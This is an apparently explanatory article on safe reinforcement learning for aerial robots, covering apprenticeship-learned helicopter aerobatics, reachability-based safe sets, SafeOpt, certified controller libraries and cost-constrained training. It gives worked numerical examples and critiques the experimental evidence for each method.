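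By the simulation lemma, this can only happen if the new policy has a real chance of reaching state-action pairs that the model predicts inaccurately. In a finite system, that chance is at least α/(16HRmax) per flight, or about 0.6% in the 50-step example with a tolerance of α = 5. Each visit to such a pair adds data on what really happens there, which improves the model. After a limited number of visits, the model predicts the pair accurately, so the number of failed policies is limited too.

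The argument works only if the data from failed tests don't make the model inaccurate for the pilot's flights. This is hard to guarantee in the continuous case, because the later data come from a changing series of policies. Abbeel and Ng prove that the model stays accurate even if an adversary picks the later data points.

*Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a comment on the conference talk, questions the "double approximation" in step 3, where the software computes an approximate policy from an approximate model. The optimiser searches for the policy that scores best, so it may choose one that scores well only because the model is wrong. Test flights expose these errors, but the helicopter has to fly the flawed policies first.

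The theorem's numbers are also far from practical. For a yard of 36 squares with four actions, flights of 50 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 5 and 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ demonstrations. That many are sufficient in the worst case, and far fewer may do. The proof explains why the loop should end, but the evidence that it ends soon comes from the 2006 flights, where the team never needed more than three rounds.

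### Flips, funnels and airshows

In 2004, the Stanford group got a helicopter to hover upside down. In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues reported the first autonomous flips and low-speed rolls that a helicopter could repeat without pausing. They also reported two versions of the "funnel", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a fast circle, tilted steeply so that its body traces a cone. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) added complete airshows, in which one manoeuvre rapidly follows another, and autorotation, which is landing with the engine disengaged.

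| Flights | Data from the pilot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and rolls (2006) | 5 minutes of upright flight | The first model was accurate enough |
| Funnels (2006) | The same data, plus funnels | 12 circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 m, after two rounds of the loop |
| Airshows (2010) | 20 minutes of general flying, plus about 10 demonstrations | On the first airshow, the typical position error fell from 3.29 m to 1.75 m after the team added data from autonomous flights |
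| Autorotation landings (2010) | 10 minutes of autorotations, plus powered flight | 25 landings without damage |

The flips are a case of distribution shift. The helicopter's sensors were less accurate upside down, so the team collected all the model's data in upright flight, and the policy then flew inverted. This worked because the team's model, unlike a table such as the one in the yard, separated gravity from the other forces on the helicopter. Measured relative to the helicopter's body, those other forces don't depend on which way up it is.

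The basic physics model was less accurate in the most aggressive manoeuvres, where it misjudged vertical acceleration by up to 3 g, mainly because it left out the airflow that the helicopter itself creates. By 2010, the team was adding learned corrections to the model, fitted separately for each part of a manoeuvre.

The 2010 system also inferred the path the pilot had meant to fly. No demonstration was perfect, but the pilot's mistakes differed from one to the next. The software took about five of the better demonstrations, stretched or compressed them in time until they lined up, and found the path that best explained them all. Teaching the helicopter a new manoeuvre took less than an hour. One was the "tic-toc", in which, according to Stanford University, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and pitches about 30 degrees back and forth. The team had repeatedly failed to write a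 workable path for it by hand, but the helicopter flew it at the first attempt using the path inferred from demonstrations.

*The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the aerobatics as being of "superhuman quality". The funnels support this most clearly, because expert pilots can hold the same accuracy for only one or two circuits. For the later manoeuvres, Abbeel and colleagues plotted a representative autonomous flight against three of the pilot's and found it typically more consistent. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. These results are good evidence of precise flying in the tested conditions, but they don't compare crash rates. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 25 landings without damage rule out only damage rates above about 11%.

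### The risk that remained

The loop still involves flying new policies on the real helicopter. The first flip controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator, but it oscillated in real flight, and the team had to increase the penalty for abrupt control changes. The theorem also assumes that the reward is given, but the helicopter's reward had 24 components that someone had to weight. Abbeel and colleagues tried an algorithm that infers the weights from a pilot's flight, but its intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, so they chose the weights by hand. People therefore screened the policies before each test, a step that the proof doesn't include.

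A safety pilot also stood by during the flights. The computer could control the helicopter only while the pilot held down a switch on the transmitter, and releasing it returned control to the pilot's sticks. If the pilot reacted in time, the team got a recording of a policy going wrong without losing the helicopter. The papers don't report how often this happened, so the successful flights don't show how many crashes the loop would have caused without a safety pilot. This arrangement also works better over an open field than in a drone's usual surroundings, because a drone flying at 45 km/h covers more than six metres in half a second, which leaves the pilot little time to react near a wall.

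Abbeel and Ng's theorem allows crashes both during the loop and after it. During the loop, a crash is one way for a test to fail. Afterwards, the theorem limits only the average shortfall from the pilot's score, and that average combines crashes with every other shortfall. Suppose the pilot scores close to 50 on a 50-step flight and the tolerance α is 1. A policy that matches the pilot on 98% of flights and crashes at take-off on the other 2% scores about 1 point less on average, so it satisfies the guarantee.

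The guarantee is also relative to the pilot's performance, so if the pilot crashes on one flight in twenty, a policy that crashes as often can meet it. A poor pilot doesn't necessarily produce a poor policy, though, because the optimiser searches for the best policy in the model instead of copying the pilot's. Abbeel and Ng point out that even bad demonstrations can be enough if they pass through the states that a good policy would visit.

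The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the dynamics correctly. Abbeel and colleagues also concede that this was almost certainly false for their helicopters. If no setting is correct, more data can't remove every error, and the argument that failed tests must eventually stop no longer holds. The researchers report that the method worked very well anyway, so the flights are evidence that it works in practice, but they don't confirm the theorem.

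The biggest reservation about using logged flights is that their usefulness depends on what the pilot was doing. In the five minutes of data behind the flips, the pilot was performing frequency sweeps, moving each control back and forth at different speeds to reveal how the helicopter responds. A rougher version of this deliberate exploration had destroyed a rotor head. With the Stanford method, the learning algorithm doesn't have to explore, but a human who can judge how far to go does some of that work instead. In autorotation, large control movements could slow the rotor until the helicopter became uncontrollable, so the pilot kept the sweeps gentle and the team took its data on large movements from powered flight. Logs from routine deliveries would contain few such sweeps, so a model fitted to them could be much less accurate than one fitted to the same number of minutes of Stanford's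 data.

People also did most of the helicopters' trajectory planning. The pilot's demonstrations supplied the path, and the learned controller followed it without having to choose a destination or avoid obstacles. For other missions, Abbeel and colleagues proposed learning a library of short manoeuvres and having a separate planner combine them. Their flights are therefore mainly evidence for learning control from a pilot.

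## The Berkeley quadrotor that learned inside a computed safe region

At Stanford, a pilot decided when to take control of the helicopter back from the computer. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) based that decision on a calculation of the heights and speeds from which a real quadrotor could still avoid the floor and the ceiling. A reinforcement learning program had full control of the thrust inside this region, and a second controller took over at its edge. The drone began with settings that let it fall, but it learned to follow a changing target height close to the ground and didn't crash while learning.

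The team, half of whom were at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that handovers between computers and pilots often lead to accidents. They also wanted a method that works with any learning algorithm and interferes only when necessary. They used a policy-gradient algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise the reward.

### Room to stop

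A drone that descends at speed v and can brake at a constant rate a needs a height of v²/(2a) to stop. If full thrust gives it a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s², and forces that the model leaves out, such as air currents, can reduce this by up to 1.5 m/s², only 3.5 m/s² is guaranteed for braking.

| Speed of descent | Height needed without disturbance | Height needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
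| 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.14 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.57 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.90 m | 1.29 m |

The safe set contains every state from which the drone can avoid failure indefinitely, provided disturbances stay within the assumed limits. A descending drone is in the safe set if its height in metres is at least v²/(2 × 3.5), where v is its speed in m/s. At 60 cm above the floor, a descent at 2 m/s is safe, but one at 3 m/s is unsafe even though the drone hasn't touched anything yet.

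The learner can take any action until the drone reaches the edge of the safe set. Suppose an untrained learner turns the motors off at a height of 1.5 metres. The drone falls 40 cm before it reaches that edge, at a height of 1.1 metres and a speed of 2.8 m/s. If the second controller then applies full thrust and keeps it on, the drone stops just at the floor in the worst case, or 33 cm above it if there is no disturbance.

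### A game against the disturbance

There may be no simple formula for the safe set when the drone has a ceiling as well as a floor, or more complicated dynamics. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the set numerically by treating flight as a game between two players, a controller that steers the drone away from failure and a disturbance that pushes it toward failure. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the disturbance has the advantage of responding to the controller's choice at every instant. Real wind doesn't respond to a drone's commands, but it could happen to be the worst possible disturbance for any given command, so the calculation has to cover that case.

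The game produces a value function V(x), the smallest margin the drone will ever have from state x if both players play optimally. The margin is the distance to the floor or ceiling, whichever is nearer, and is negative beyond them. In the example, a drone one metre above the floor and descending at 2 m/s needs 0.57 metres to stop, so V is 0.43 metres. The safe set is all states where V is zero or more.

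Fisac and colleagues found V by solving a partial differential equation on a grid of heights and speeds. A version with separate time steps shows how it works:

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\, V_k(x') \Big\}$$

Here l(x) is the current margin, u is the thrust command, d is the disturbance, and x′ is the state one time step later. The calculation starts with V₀ = l, which covers only the present. Each repetition extends the calculation one step further ahead, until the values stop changing. The formula resembles the Q-learning update, but it keeps the smallest margin instead of adding up rewards. It also takes x′ from a model, so the values can be computed without crashing the drone.

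Under the takeover rule, the drone executes the learner's command if V(x) is greater than zero. Otherwise it executes the command that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance, which near the floor means full thrust. The drone can't leave the safe set without crossing its edge, and at the edge this command keeps V from falling under any disturbance within the assumed limits. Fisac and colleagues chose the safest command, rather than the safe command nearest to the learner's as in many safety filters, because it gains some extra margin in case the model is wrong.

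A wrong model can still cause a crash. Suppose the disturbance near the floor is really 3 m/s², twice the assumed limit, so the drone can brake at only 2 m/s². If it descends at 2 m/s, the second controller takes over at 57 cm as planned, but the drone still hits the floor at 1.3 m/s.

### Estimating the disturbance in flight

A very wide limit on the disturbance would prevent this but shrink the safe set. With a limit of 4 m/s² in the example, the drone would need two metres to stop from 2 m/s, and the learner would have little room to try anything. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimated the disturbance from flight data. At each moment, the drone's measured acceleration minus the acceleration the model predicts gives one measurement of the disturbance.

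A Gaussian process turns these scattered measurements into an estimate of the disturbance at every height and speed, based on the assumption that similar states have similar disturbances. It gives a mean and a standard deviation for each state, and the drone's 95% limits are the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

Suppose the disturbance estimate starts at 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². If the drone measures a disturbance of −0.8 in one state, the limits there narrow from ±1.96 to between −1.15 and −0.38. In a state further away, where the assumed correlation with the first is 0.61, the same measurement narrows them only to between −2.04 and 1.11. The drone therefore becomes less cautious mainly around states where it has flown.

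The 95% applies to each state separately, so it isn't the probability that a whole flight is safe. The figure also depends on how smoothly the disturbance varies from state to state, which the software has to estimate from the data.

Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes, which is too long if the drone is already descending into unexpected airflow. Between updates, the software runs a faster check. It uses all measurements so far to compute the probability that the disturbance in the current state lies within the limits used to compute the current safe set. If that probability drops below a threshold, the second controller takes over, even if V is still positive. Suppose that new measurements near the more distant state above move the mean there to −1.5 and leave the standard deviation unchanged. The probability falls from 95% to 75%, so the drone would retreat if the threshold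 were 80%.

Retreating helps because the model doesn't have to be right everywhere. Fisac and colleagues prove that it is enough for the limits to hold along one contour of V. If the limits are wrong below half a metre but right along the contour where V is 0.6 metres, the second controller can keep the drone inside that contour indefinitely, as long as it takes over before the drone crosses it.

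Ideally, the software would compute the probability that such a contour exists, which would give a lower limit on the chance of staying safe forever. But the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, and even an approximation was slow, so in the real flights the software checked only the drone's current state. This check gives a guarantee only for that moment, but Fisac and colleagues describe it as a useful heuristic beyond that.

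### From free fall to a fan

The drone flew indoors, between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 metres apart, while cameras tracked its position. An existing on-board controller kept the drone level and stopped it drifting sideways. This left two state variables, height and vertical speed, and one command, the thrust.

In the first experiment, a Pelican quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 10 cm. All the learner's parameters started at zero, so its first action was to let the drone fall. The second controller applied full thrust and stopped the fall a short distance above the ground. For the next few seconds, each time full thrust pushed the drone back into the safe set, the learner regained control and usually let it sink again. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to make the drone climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the target heights. By then the second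 controller took over only on the steep descents.

This safeguard slowed learning. While the second controller flies, the drone collects no information about how the learner's policy would have performed. A learner that starts with a bad policy therefore spends much of its time at the edge of the safe set, where it learns least.

The disturbance limit in that flight was a fixed ±1.5 m/s². In a second experiment, the Pelican started with the same limit and replaced it with estimates from its own data. After ten seconds of flight, the software took about two seconds to compute a new safe set. This set was too large, because ten seconds of data had made the disturbance limits too narrow. The drone soon measured disturbances close to those limits, and the check made it retreat several times before it could approach the ground. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the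 second but larger than the first, and the check didn't intervene again.

A short flight log can make a model overconfident, so a safe region computed from logged flights may be wrong. Here, only measurements from new flight revealed the mistake.

The fan test was a harder test of the check. A Hummingbird, a lighter quadrotor that wind affects more, followed a slow up-and-down path with a disturbance limit of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the ground that blew at the drone from the side and slightly upwards. The airflow was stronger when the drone was lower. To hold position against the airflow, the on-board controller used some of the drone's control capacity, and this disturbed the vertical motion in a way the model didn't include.

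Without the check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, and did so again when its path next led down into the airflow. With the check, it detected the mismatch near the floor, climbed away and avoided the area for the rest of the flight. The takeover rule was active in both cases, so the drone crashed despite having a computed safe set and a controller designed for the worst case. This happened because the real disturbance was outside the range the calculation had allowed for.

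Fisac and colleagues call the result strong evidence that the local check works under more general conditions. It convincingly demonstrates that the check can work, since the same drone crashed without it. But the comparison shows only one flight with the check and one without, which is little evidence of how often the check would fail. The fan was also a favourable case, because its effect built up gradually and the drone had some warning. The theory assumes that the disturbance depends on the drone's state and changes smoothly with it. A sudden gust close to the floor would break that assumption and might leave no time to retreat.

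The team chose the heights that the learner followed, so these flights tested control rather than route planning. But the takeover rule doesn't depend on the learner's objective, so it could also protect a drone that plans its own path, as long as someone can compute the safe set.

### SafeOpt: trying only settings that should work

Learning on a real drone can also be safe without a model of how the drone moves. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a controller with SafeOpt, an algorithm that tests only settings it predicts to be good enough. SafeOpt also uses a Gaussian process, but to predict how well the drone will fly with each setting. After each test flight it updates the prediction and picks the next setting from this set:

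$$S_n = \{\theta : \mu_{n-1}(\theta) - \beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(\theta) \ge J_{\min}\}$$

Here θ is a combination of controller settings, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its predicted performance after the earlier tests, and J_min is the lowest acceptable performance. The factor β sets how cautious SafeOpt is, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2. With J_min at 0, SafeOpt can test a combination with a predicted performance of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, because the lower bound is 10 − 2 × 4 = 2. If the standard deviation is 6, the lower bound is −2 and SafeOpt cannot test the combination. Tests of similar combinations may later reduce the uncertainty enough to allow it.

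SafeOpt narrows the set to settings that might be the best so far and settings whose results might show that others are safe too. It then tests the one whose performance is most uncertain, so it works outwards from a setting already known to be safe.

Berkenkamp and colleagues flew a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, the same model that Gandhi and colleagues later used in an experiment with 11,500 crashes. SafeOpt tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone reacts to its position error and to its speed in one horizontal direction. There were 10,000 possible combinations, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. In each test, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. The starting controller was stable but performed poorly, and the team set the performance threshold close to its level.

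After 30 tests, SafeOpt had found settings that gave a fast and smooth response, and no test had fallen below the threshold. An ordinary version of the algorithm, which optimizes without regard to safety, would have started with settings that make the drone unstable.

The bound still leaves some risk. At β = 2, a setting that only just qualifies has a 2.3% chance of performing below the threshold, even if the Gaussian process is right. If all 30 tests had been that close and independent of each other, the chance of at least one failure would have been about 50%. Settings further inside the set carry less risk, and the drone can score poorly without crashing. It could also collide with something during a test that scores well, because SafeOpt measures performance over the whole test and can't intervene partway through.

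SafeOpt could not have let the Pelican start from free fall because it needs safe initial settings. It also relies on an assumption about how quickly performance changes between settings. With two parameters to tune, 30 tests covered the safe region. A neural network has thousands of parameters, so tuning them this way would take far too many flights.

### Too many variables for a grid

The main practical obstacle to computing safe sets is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Bansal and colleagues explain. With 100 values per variable, height and vertical speed need 10,000 grid points. A drone described by ten variables for position, velocity and orientation needs 10²⁰ points, which would take up 400 million terabytes at four bytes each.

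Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both the reachability calculation and the Gaussian process scale poorly. One remedy is to split the problem into parts that hardly affect each other and compute a safe set for each. Their experiment did something similar by leaving sideways motion to the on-board controller. The fan test showed the weakness of this split, because the sideways airflow disturbed the vertical motion through a link that the split had ignored.

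*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids computing the whole safe set. It starts with a small region around hovering, in which a simple controller provably keeps the drone safe, and adds a backup policy used only to bring the drone back there. The drone's current state is safe if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches the small region in time without breaking a safety limit. The software needs one simulated recovery per decision instead of a grid. It then uses a control barrier function to replace the learner's command with the nearest one that keeps such a recovery possible.

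The size of the safe region depends on how good the backup policy is. In the stopping example, a backup policy that brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead of 3.5 m/s² needs 80 cm instead of 57 cm to stop from 2 m/s, so the drone has to stay higher. Yun and colleagues therefore trained the backup policy by reinforcement learning. The policy scores βᴺ if it safely reaches the small region after N steps, where β is slightly below 1, and zero if it fails. With β = 0.99, a recovery in 50 steps scores 0.61 and one in 100 steps scores 0.37. The backup policy can be an uncertified neural network because the software checks the recovery it produces each time.

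Yun and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to follow a powerloop, a vertical loop with a full flip, as far as it could without crossing a ceiling half a metre below the top of the loop. They sampled states relevant to this manoeuvre and counted how many the backup policy could recover from within two seconds.

| Sampled states | Hand-designed backup policy | Learned backup policy |
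|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 84% |
| Along the loop, away from the ceiling | 77.7% | 96.1% |
| Below the part of the loop that crosses the ceiling | 47.3% | 78.6% |
| Within 25 cm of the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |

These percentages measure how much room the drone has, not how often it stays safe. With either backup policy, it stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes, because the software kept it out of states from which it couldn't recover. The larger region let it fly closer to the loop, and its typical position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. When Yun and colleagues switched off command correction for one trained policy, the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes. The safety therefore came from the correction, because the policy hadn't learned to stay below the ceiling on its own.

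There is also some evidence that the learned backup policy loses little of the true safe set. For a simulated vehicle with only three state variables, where a grid calculation was still feasible, the policy covered 98% of the safe set at one fixed speed with a recovery time of three seconds.

The perfect record on the powerloop is less impressive than it looks because Yun and colleagues assume an exact model of the drone with no disturbance, and they tested the method in a simulator that uses the same model. The safety limit covered only the ceiling, so flying into the ground wouldn't have counted as a violation. They leave uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware to future work. Their method handles the large number of variables but depends on the model even more than the Berkeley drone did. That drone allowed for a disturbance and checked its estimate in flight.

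### Choosing among certified controllers

A learner that only picks from a library of certified controllers doesn't need a takeover rule. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, tested this on a simulated quadcopter. They compared a trained policy with three others, one of which picked controllers at random. None of the four had an unsafe run in 40 attempts each, but the random policy flew worse than the trained one and switched controllers an average of 987 times per run, compared with 27. Forty safe runs per policy rule out only failure rates above about 7%.

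The proof had a gap because Tsai and colleagues certified each controller separately. Each certificate is a number, similar to energy, that falls as the drone settles onto its path. With separate certificates, one controller can lower its own number while raising another's, and switching rapidly between two stable controllers can make a drone unstable. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, published later in 2026, closes the gap with a library of 81 controllers that all lower the same number. The learner can then switch controllers at any time, including at random during training, without the drone leaving the certified region. This region limits how far the drone strays from its reference path, so it protects against obstacles only if the path itself stays well clear of them.

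The drawback of this approach is that it leaves little to learn. In simulation, the trained policy had a typical hovering error of 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 millimetres for a single, equally safe fixed controller from the same library.

The certificate assumes an exact model, motors that never reach their limits and no sensor delay, so the simulations also tested what happens when these assumptions fail. With errors in the drone's mass, inertia and motor strength, every run stayed safe, but the trained policy reached its target in time in only 22.5% of them. With a sensor delay of 60 milliseconds, the certified library was safe in every run, while a library without a shared certificate was safe in only 2%.

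The comparison doesn't show that the shared certificate caused this difference, because the uncertified library also included faster-reacting controllers, which generally tolerate delay less well. Both libraries were safe in every run without delay, but no policy was safe with a delay of 100 milliseconds.

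## Quadrotor navigation trained with a collision limit instead of a penalty

Computed safe sets and certified controllers restrict what a drone may do at every moment. A looser approach lets the policy try anything in training, measures the harm, and raises the penalty for it until the average harm falls below a chosen limit. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a quadrotor this way to fly between pillars, so that they would not have to choose the size of the penalty by hand.

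### Why the size of a penalty is hard to choose

The reward of −500 for hitting the wall in the yard is a penalty of this kind. If it were −20, flying straight along the wall would score higher than the detour, even though the straight path loses nearly one drone in ten. A penalty can also be too large. Suppose a designer wants to use the same penalty in two rooms, and the drone can choose among three policies.

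| Policy | Reward in an open room | Reward in a cluttered room | Collision rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 5 | 8% |
| Careful | 8 | 3 | 1% |
| Hovering at the start | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each policy's score is its reward minus the penalty times its collision rate. With a penalty of 20, the fast policy scores highest in both rooms. With a penalty of 500, the careful policy scores 8 − 5 = 3 in the open room but 3 − 5 = −2 in the cluttered one, where hovering scores best. A penalty of 100 would select the careful policy in both rooms, but the designer can only discover this by training several times. A limit of "at most 2% collisions" selects the careful policy in both rooms without this tuning.

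Mestres and colleagues used fixed penalties to train a policy for a simulated Crazyflie. The policy achieved a higher reward by being less safe, and larger penalties made training unstable.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

A constrained Markov decision process states the requirement directly:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

J_R is the expected total reward of a flight under policy π, J_C is its expected cost, and d is the limit. If a collision costs 1 and ends the flight, J_C is the collision rate, and d = 0.02 means 2%. The usual way to solve the problem is to combine both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

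$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the learner simply faces a penalty of λ per collision. The difference from an ordinary penalty is that λ, the Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. The software improves the policy for the current λ, measures the cost, and then corrects λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

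Suppose the measured collision rate is 5%, the limit is 2% and the step size η is 10. Then λ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.3, and each collision counts for slightly more in the next round. If the rate later drops to 1%, λ falls by 0.1 per round.

In the open room, the fast policy scores best until λ passes 28.6. If λ starts at 0, it rises by 0.6 per round, so the drone flies the fast policy for 48 rounds. Then the drone switches to the careful policy, and λ slowly falls until the fast policy scores best again a few rounds later. From then on, the drone alternates between six careful rounds and one fast round. The collision rate over this cycle averages exactly 2%, but no single policy has that rate. A neural network changes more gradually, but it can also swing between fast and careful flight.

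### Gradients through the simulator

Most reinforcement learning treats the simulator as a black box, so the learner needs many trials to work out which actions helped. Tan and colleagues used a differentiable simulator, which also computes how a small change in the policy would change the flight. If f is the simulator's rule for one time step, x the drone's state, u its command and θ the policy's parameters, the effect carries forward like this:

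$$\frac{dx_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\frac{dx_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_t}\frac{du_t}{d\theta}$$

Suppose the drone is on course to pass 10 cm from a pillar. An extra sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² for one 0.03-second time step adds 0.03 m/s of sideways speed, so one second later the drone is 3 cm further from the pillar. The simulator calculates this change without a second flight.

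Tan and colleagues limited a smooth cost based on the distance from the drone's centre to the nearest pillar, because a collision count doesn't change when the drone passes 3 cm further away. The cost is about 1 at the pillar's surface and rises towards 2 inside it. It falls to 0.67 at 10 cm and 0.59 at 13 cm. They set the limit at 0.35, which corresponds to a distance of about 26 cm, not a collision rate of 35%.

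They also had to combine the costs of all 300 time steps in a flight. An ordinary average hides brief collisions. If the cost is 1 for ten steps and 0.1 for the rest, the average is only 0.13. Tan and colleagues used a "log-mean-exp":

$$C = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} e^{\kappa c_t}\Big)$$

Here c is the cost at each of the T steps. As κ increases, the score moves from near the average cost to near the maximum. With the paper's value of 20, the same flight scores 0.83. When a flight with a collision was paired with one without, the colliding flight had the higher score in 99.8% of pairs, compared with 69.7% when the costs were summed instead.

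Capping the cost at 2 also let λ settle. Without the cap, λ kept climbing throughout training, because one deep collision raised it a lot while a safe flight barely lowered it.

### How the quadrotor did

The policy commands total thrust and rotation rates and must also find its own way around the pillars, so it handles both control and a simple form of trajectory planning. It receives the exact position and radius of every pillar. Tan and colleagues trained it in simulated rooms with four pillars, each 1.4 metres across, at speeds of up to about 1 m/s. They then compared several policies on 10,240 simulated routes that all had an obstacle in the way.

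| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided | Task cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 4 | 100% | 99.23% | 0.34 |
| Fixed λ = 16 | 67.9% | 8.66% | 6.76 |
| Fixed λ = 32 | 19.4% | 0.29% | 12.05 |
| B2N, fixed penalty | 100% | 0.00% | 1.70 |
| B2N without simulator gradients | 90.5% | 0.18% | 3.48 |
| CGPO, limit on total cost of 5 | 10.3% | 4.12% | 6.40 |
| CGPO, limit on total cost of 40 | 97.7% | 92.75% | 0.52 |
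| Adjusted λ | 100% | 0.44% | 1.17 |

The task cost measures how closely and smoothly the drone follows the desired velocity. A flight can count as reaching the goal even if the simulated drone passed through a pillar on the way, so the policy with λ = 4 could reach every goal and still collide on almost every flight. B2N is an earlier method with a different penalty for coming close to obstacles, and CGPO is an earlier constrained method that limits the total cost of a flight.

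The three runs with fixed λ show the designer's problem, since none gave a policy that was both safe and useful. The adjusted λ started at 8 and ended at 2.29, lower than any of the fixed values. At that point the learner faced the same objective as under a fixed penalty of 2.29, so the benefit probably came from how λ changed during training. Tan and colleagues report no run with λ fixed at 2.29, which would have tested this.

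The results for B2N weaken the case against penalties. B2N was trained with a fixed penalty, and it reached every goal without a collision. The constrained policy had a 31% lower task cost but flew much closer to the pillars. In 95% of flights, B2N kept the drone's centre at least 66 cm from the nearest surface, compared with 1.8 cm for the constrained policy. Tan and colleagues counted a collision only when the drone's centre entered a pillar. Under the constrained policy, a real drone with arms 10 cm long would therefore have hit something in at least 5% of flights, rather than the 0.44% they counted.

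The constrained policy also exceeded its limit in this test, with an average score of 0.57 against a limit of 0.35. This is probably because the starting points and goals in training were random, so many routes had nothing in the way. A limit on expected cost applies to the mix of flights used in training, and a policy can exceed it on a harder mix.

When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of pillars and narrowed the smallest gaps to half a metre, the constrained policy reached 99.0% of its goals and B2N reached 58.3%. B2N had learned to keep more distance from pillars than the narrowest gaps allowed, since a drone in the middle of a half-metre gap is 25 cm from either side. A smaller penalty might have helped B2N. Neither policy was safe in this test. In the worst 5% of flights, the constrained policy went at least 19 cm into a pillar, and B2N at least 38 cm.

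The policy, trained only in simulation, also flew on a real quadrotor without further training. Cameras tracked the drone, and physical objects stood in for the virtual pillars it had to avoid. It completed ten test routes without entering a pillar, which rules out only failure rates above about 26%. On a separate circuit of twelve legs, it reached every goal but went 8 cm into a virtual pillar on one leg.

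### A forest with a cost limit

In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied a cost limit to a drone that has to detect its obstacles. Their simulated drone crosses a 40-metre square of forest using a laser sensor with a four-metre range. The policy chooses velocities, and an existing controller flies the aircraft. They trained the policy with PPO, a common algorithm that keeps each policy change small, and adjusted λ as described above. The cost is 1 for a collision, plus a smaller amount for coming too close to an obstacle.

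| Obstacles | Success with penalties only | With a cost limit added | With a limit and gradually denser forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 200 | 70.3% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| 300 | 66.4% | 86.7% | 94.5% |

All these rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test flights per forest. The gain in the densest forest is far too large to be luck, but 124 successes in 128 flights are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

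The constrained policy kept a penalty of 50 for collisions and a reward for staying away from obstacles, so the experiment doesn't test a constraint as a replacement for a penalty. A different algorithm, TD3, reached 93%, 89% and 80% in the three forests without a cost limit, so part of the improvement might have been possible without a constraint.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues limited the average cost per time step, which can allow frequent collisions. Suppose the limit is 0.01, a collision has a cost of 1, and coming too close has no cost. A policy that crashes on the hundredth step of every flight then has an average cost of exactly 0.01 per step, so it satisfies the constraint.

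### Airspace rules as costs

A drone over a city also has to obey rules unrelated to collisions. Gong and Chang (2025), in *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace*, simulated a drone that collects data from ground stations in a 500-metre square. It has to stay out of no-fly zones, slow from 10 to 5 m/s over residential areas, avoid other drones and land before its energy runs out.

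Gong and Chang wrote these rules down as constraints but trained the drone with nine weighted reward terms. The drone earns 8 points per step for collecting data, but loses at most 0.4 for being in a no-fly zone and 0.6 for flying at full speed over houses. One step of data collection therefore offsets at least 20 steps in a no-fly zone. With an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the drone sometimes broke the speed limit over houses. Gong and Chang reduced violations by letting a large language model choose the action whenever an obstacle or a no-fly zone was near.

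A constrained version would give each rule its own cost, limit and multiplier. If the drone broke the speed limit too often, only the multiplier for speeding would rise, and nobody would have to rebalance the other terms. This works for rules that tolerate some violations, such as a noise target. An absolute ban would set the limit d to 0, and the multiplier λ could then never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit. A single entry into a no-fly zone early in training would permanently raise the penalty. For bans, it makes more sense to correct each forbidden action before the drone carries it out.

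### What the limit leaves open

A policy that meets a 2% limit on collisions can still have an 81% chance of at least one collision over 83 flights, the number in the earlier training example. Tan and colleagues' stricter score can also let a collision through, because they combined the flights in each batch of 256 with a κ of only 5, which puts the result closer to the average than to the worst score. If 255 flights score 0.30 and one scores 1.0 because the drone cut through a pillar, the batch scores 0.32 and passes.

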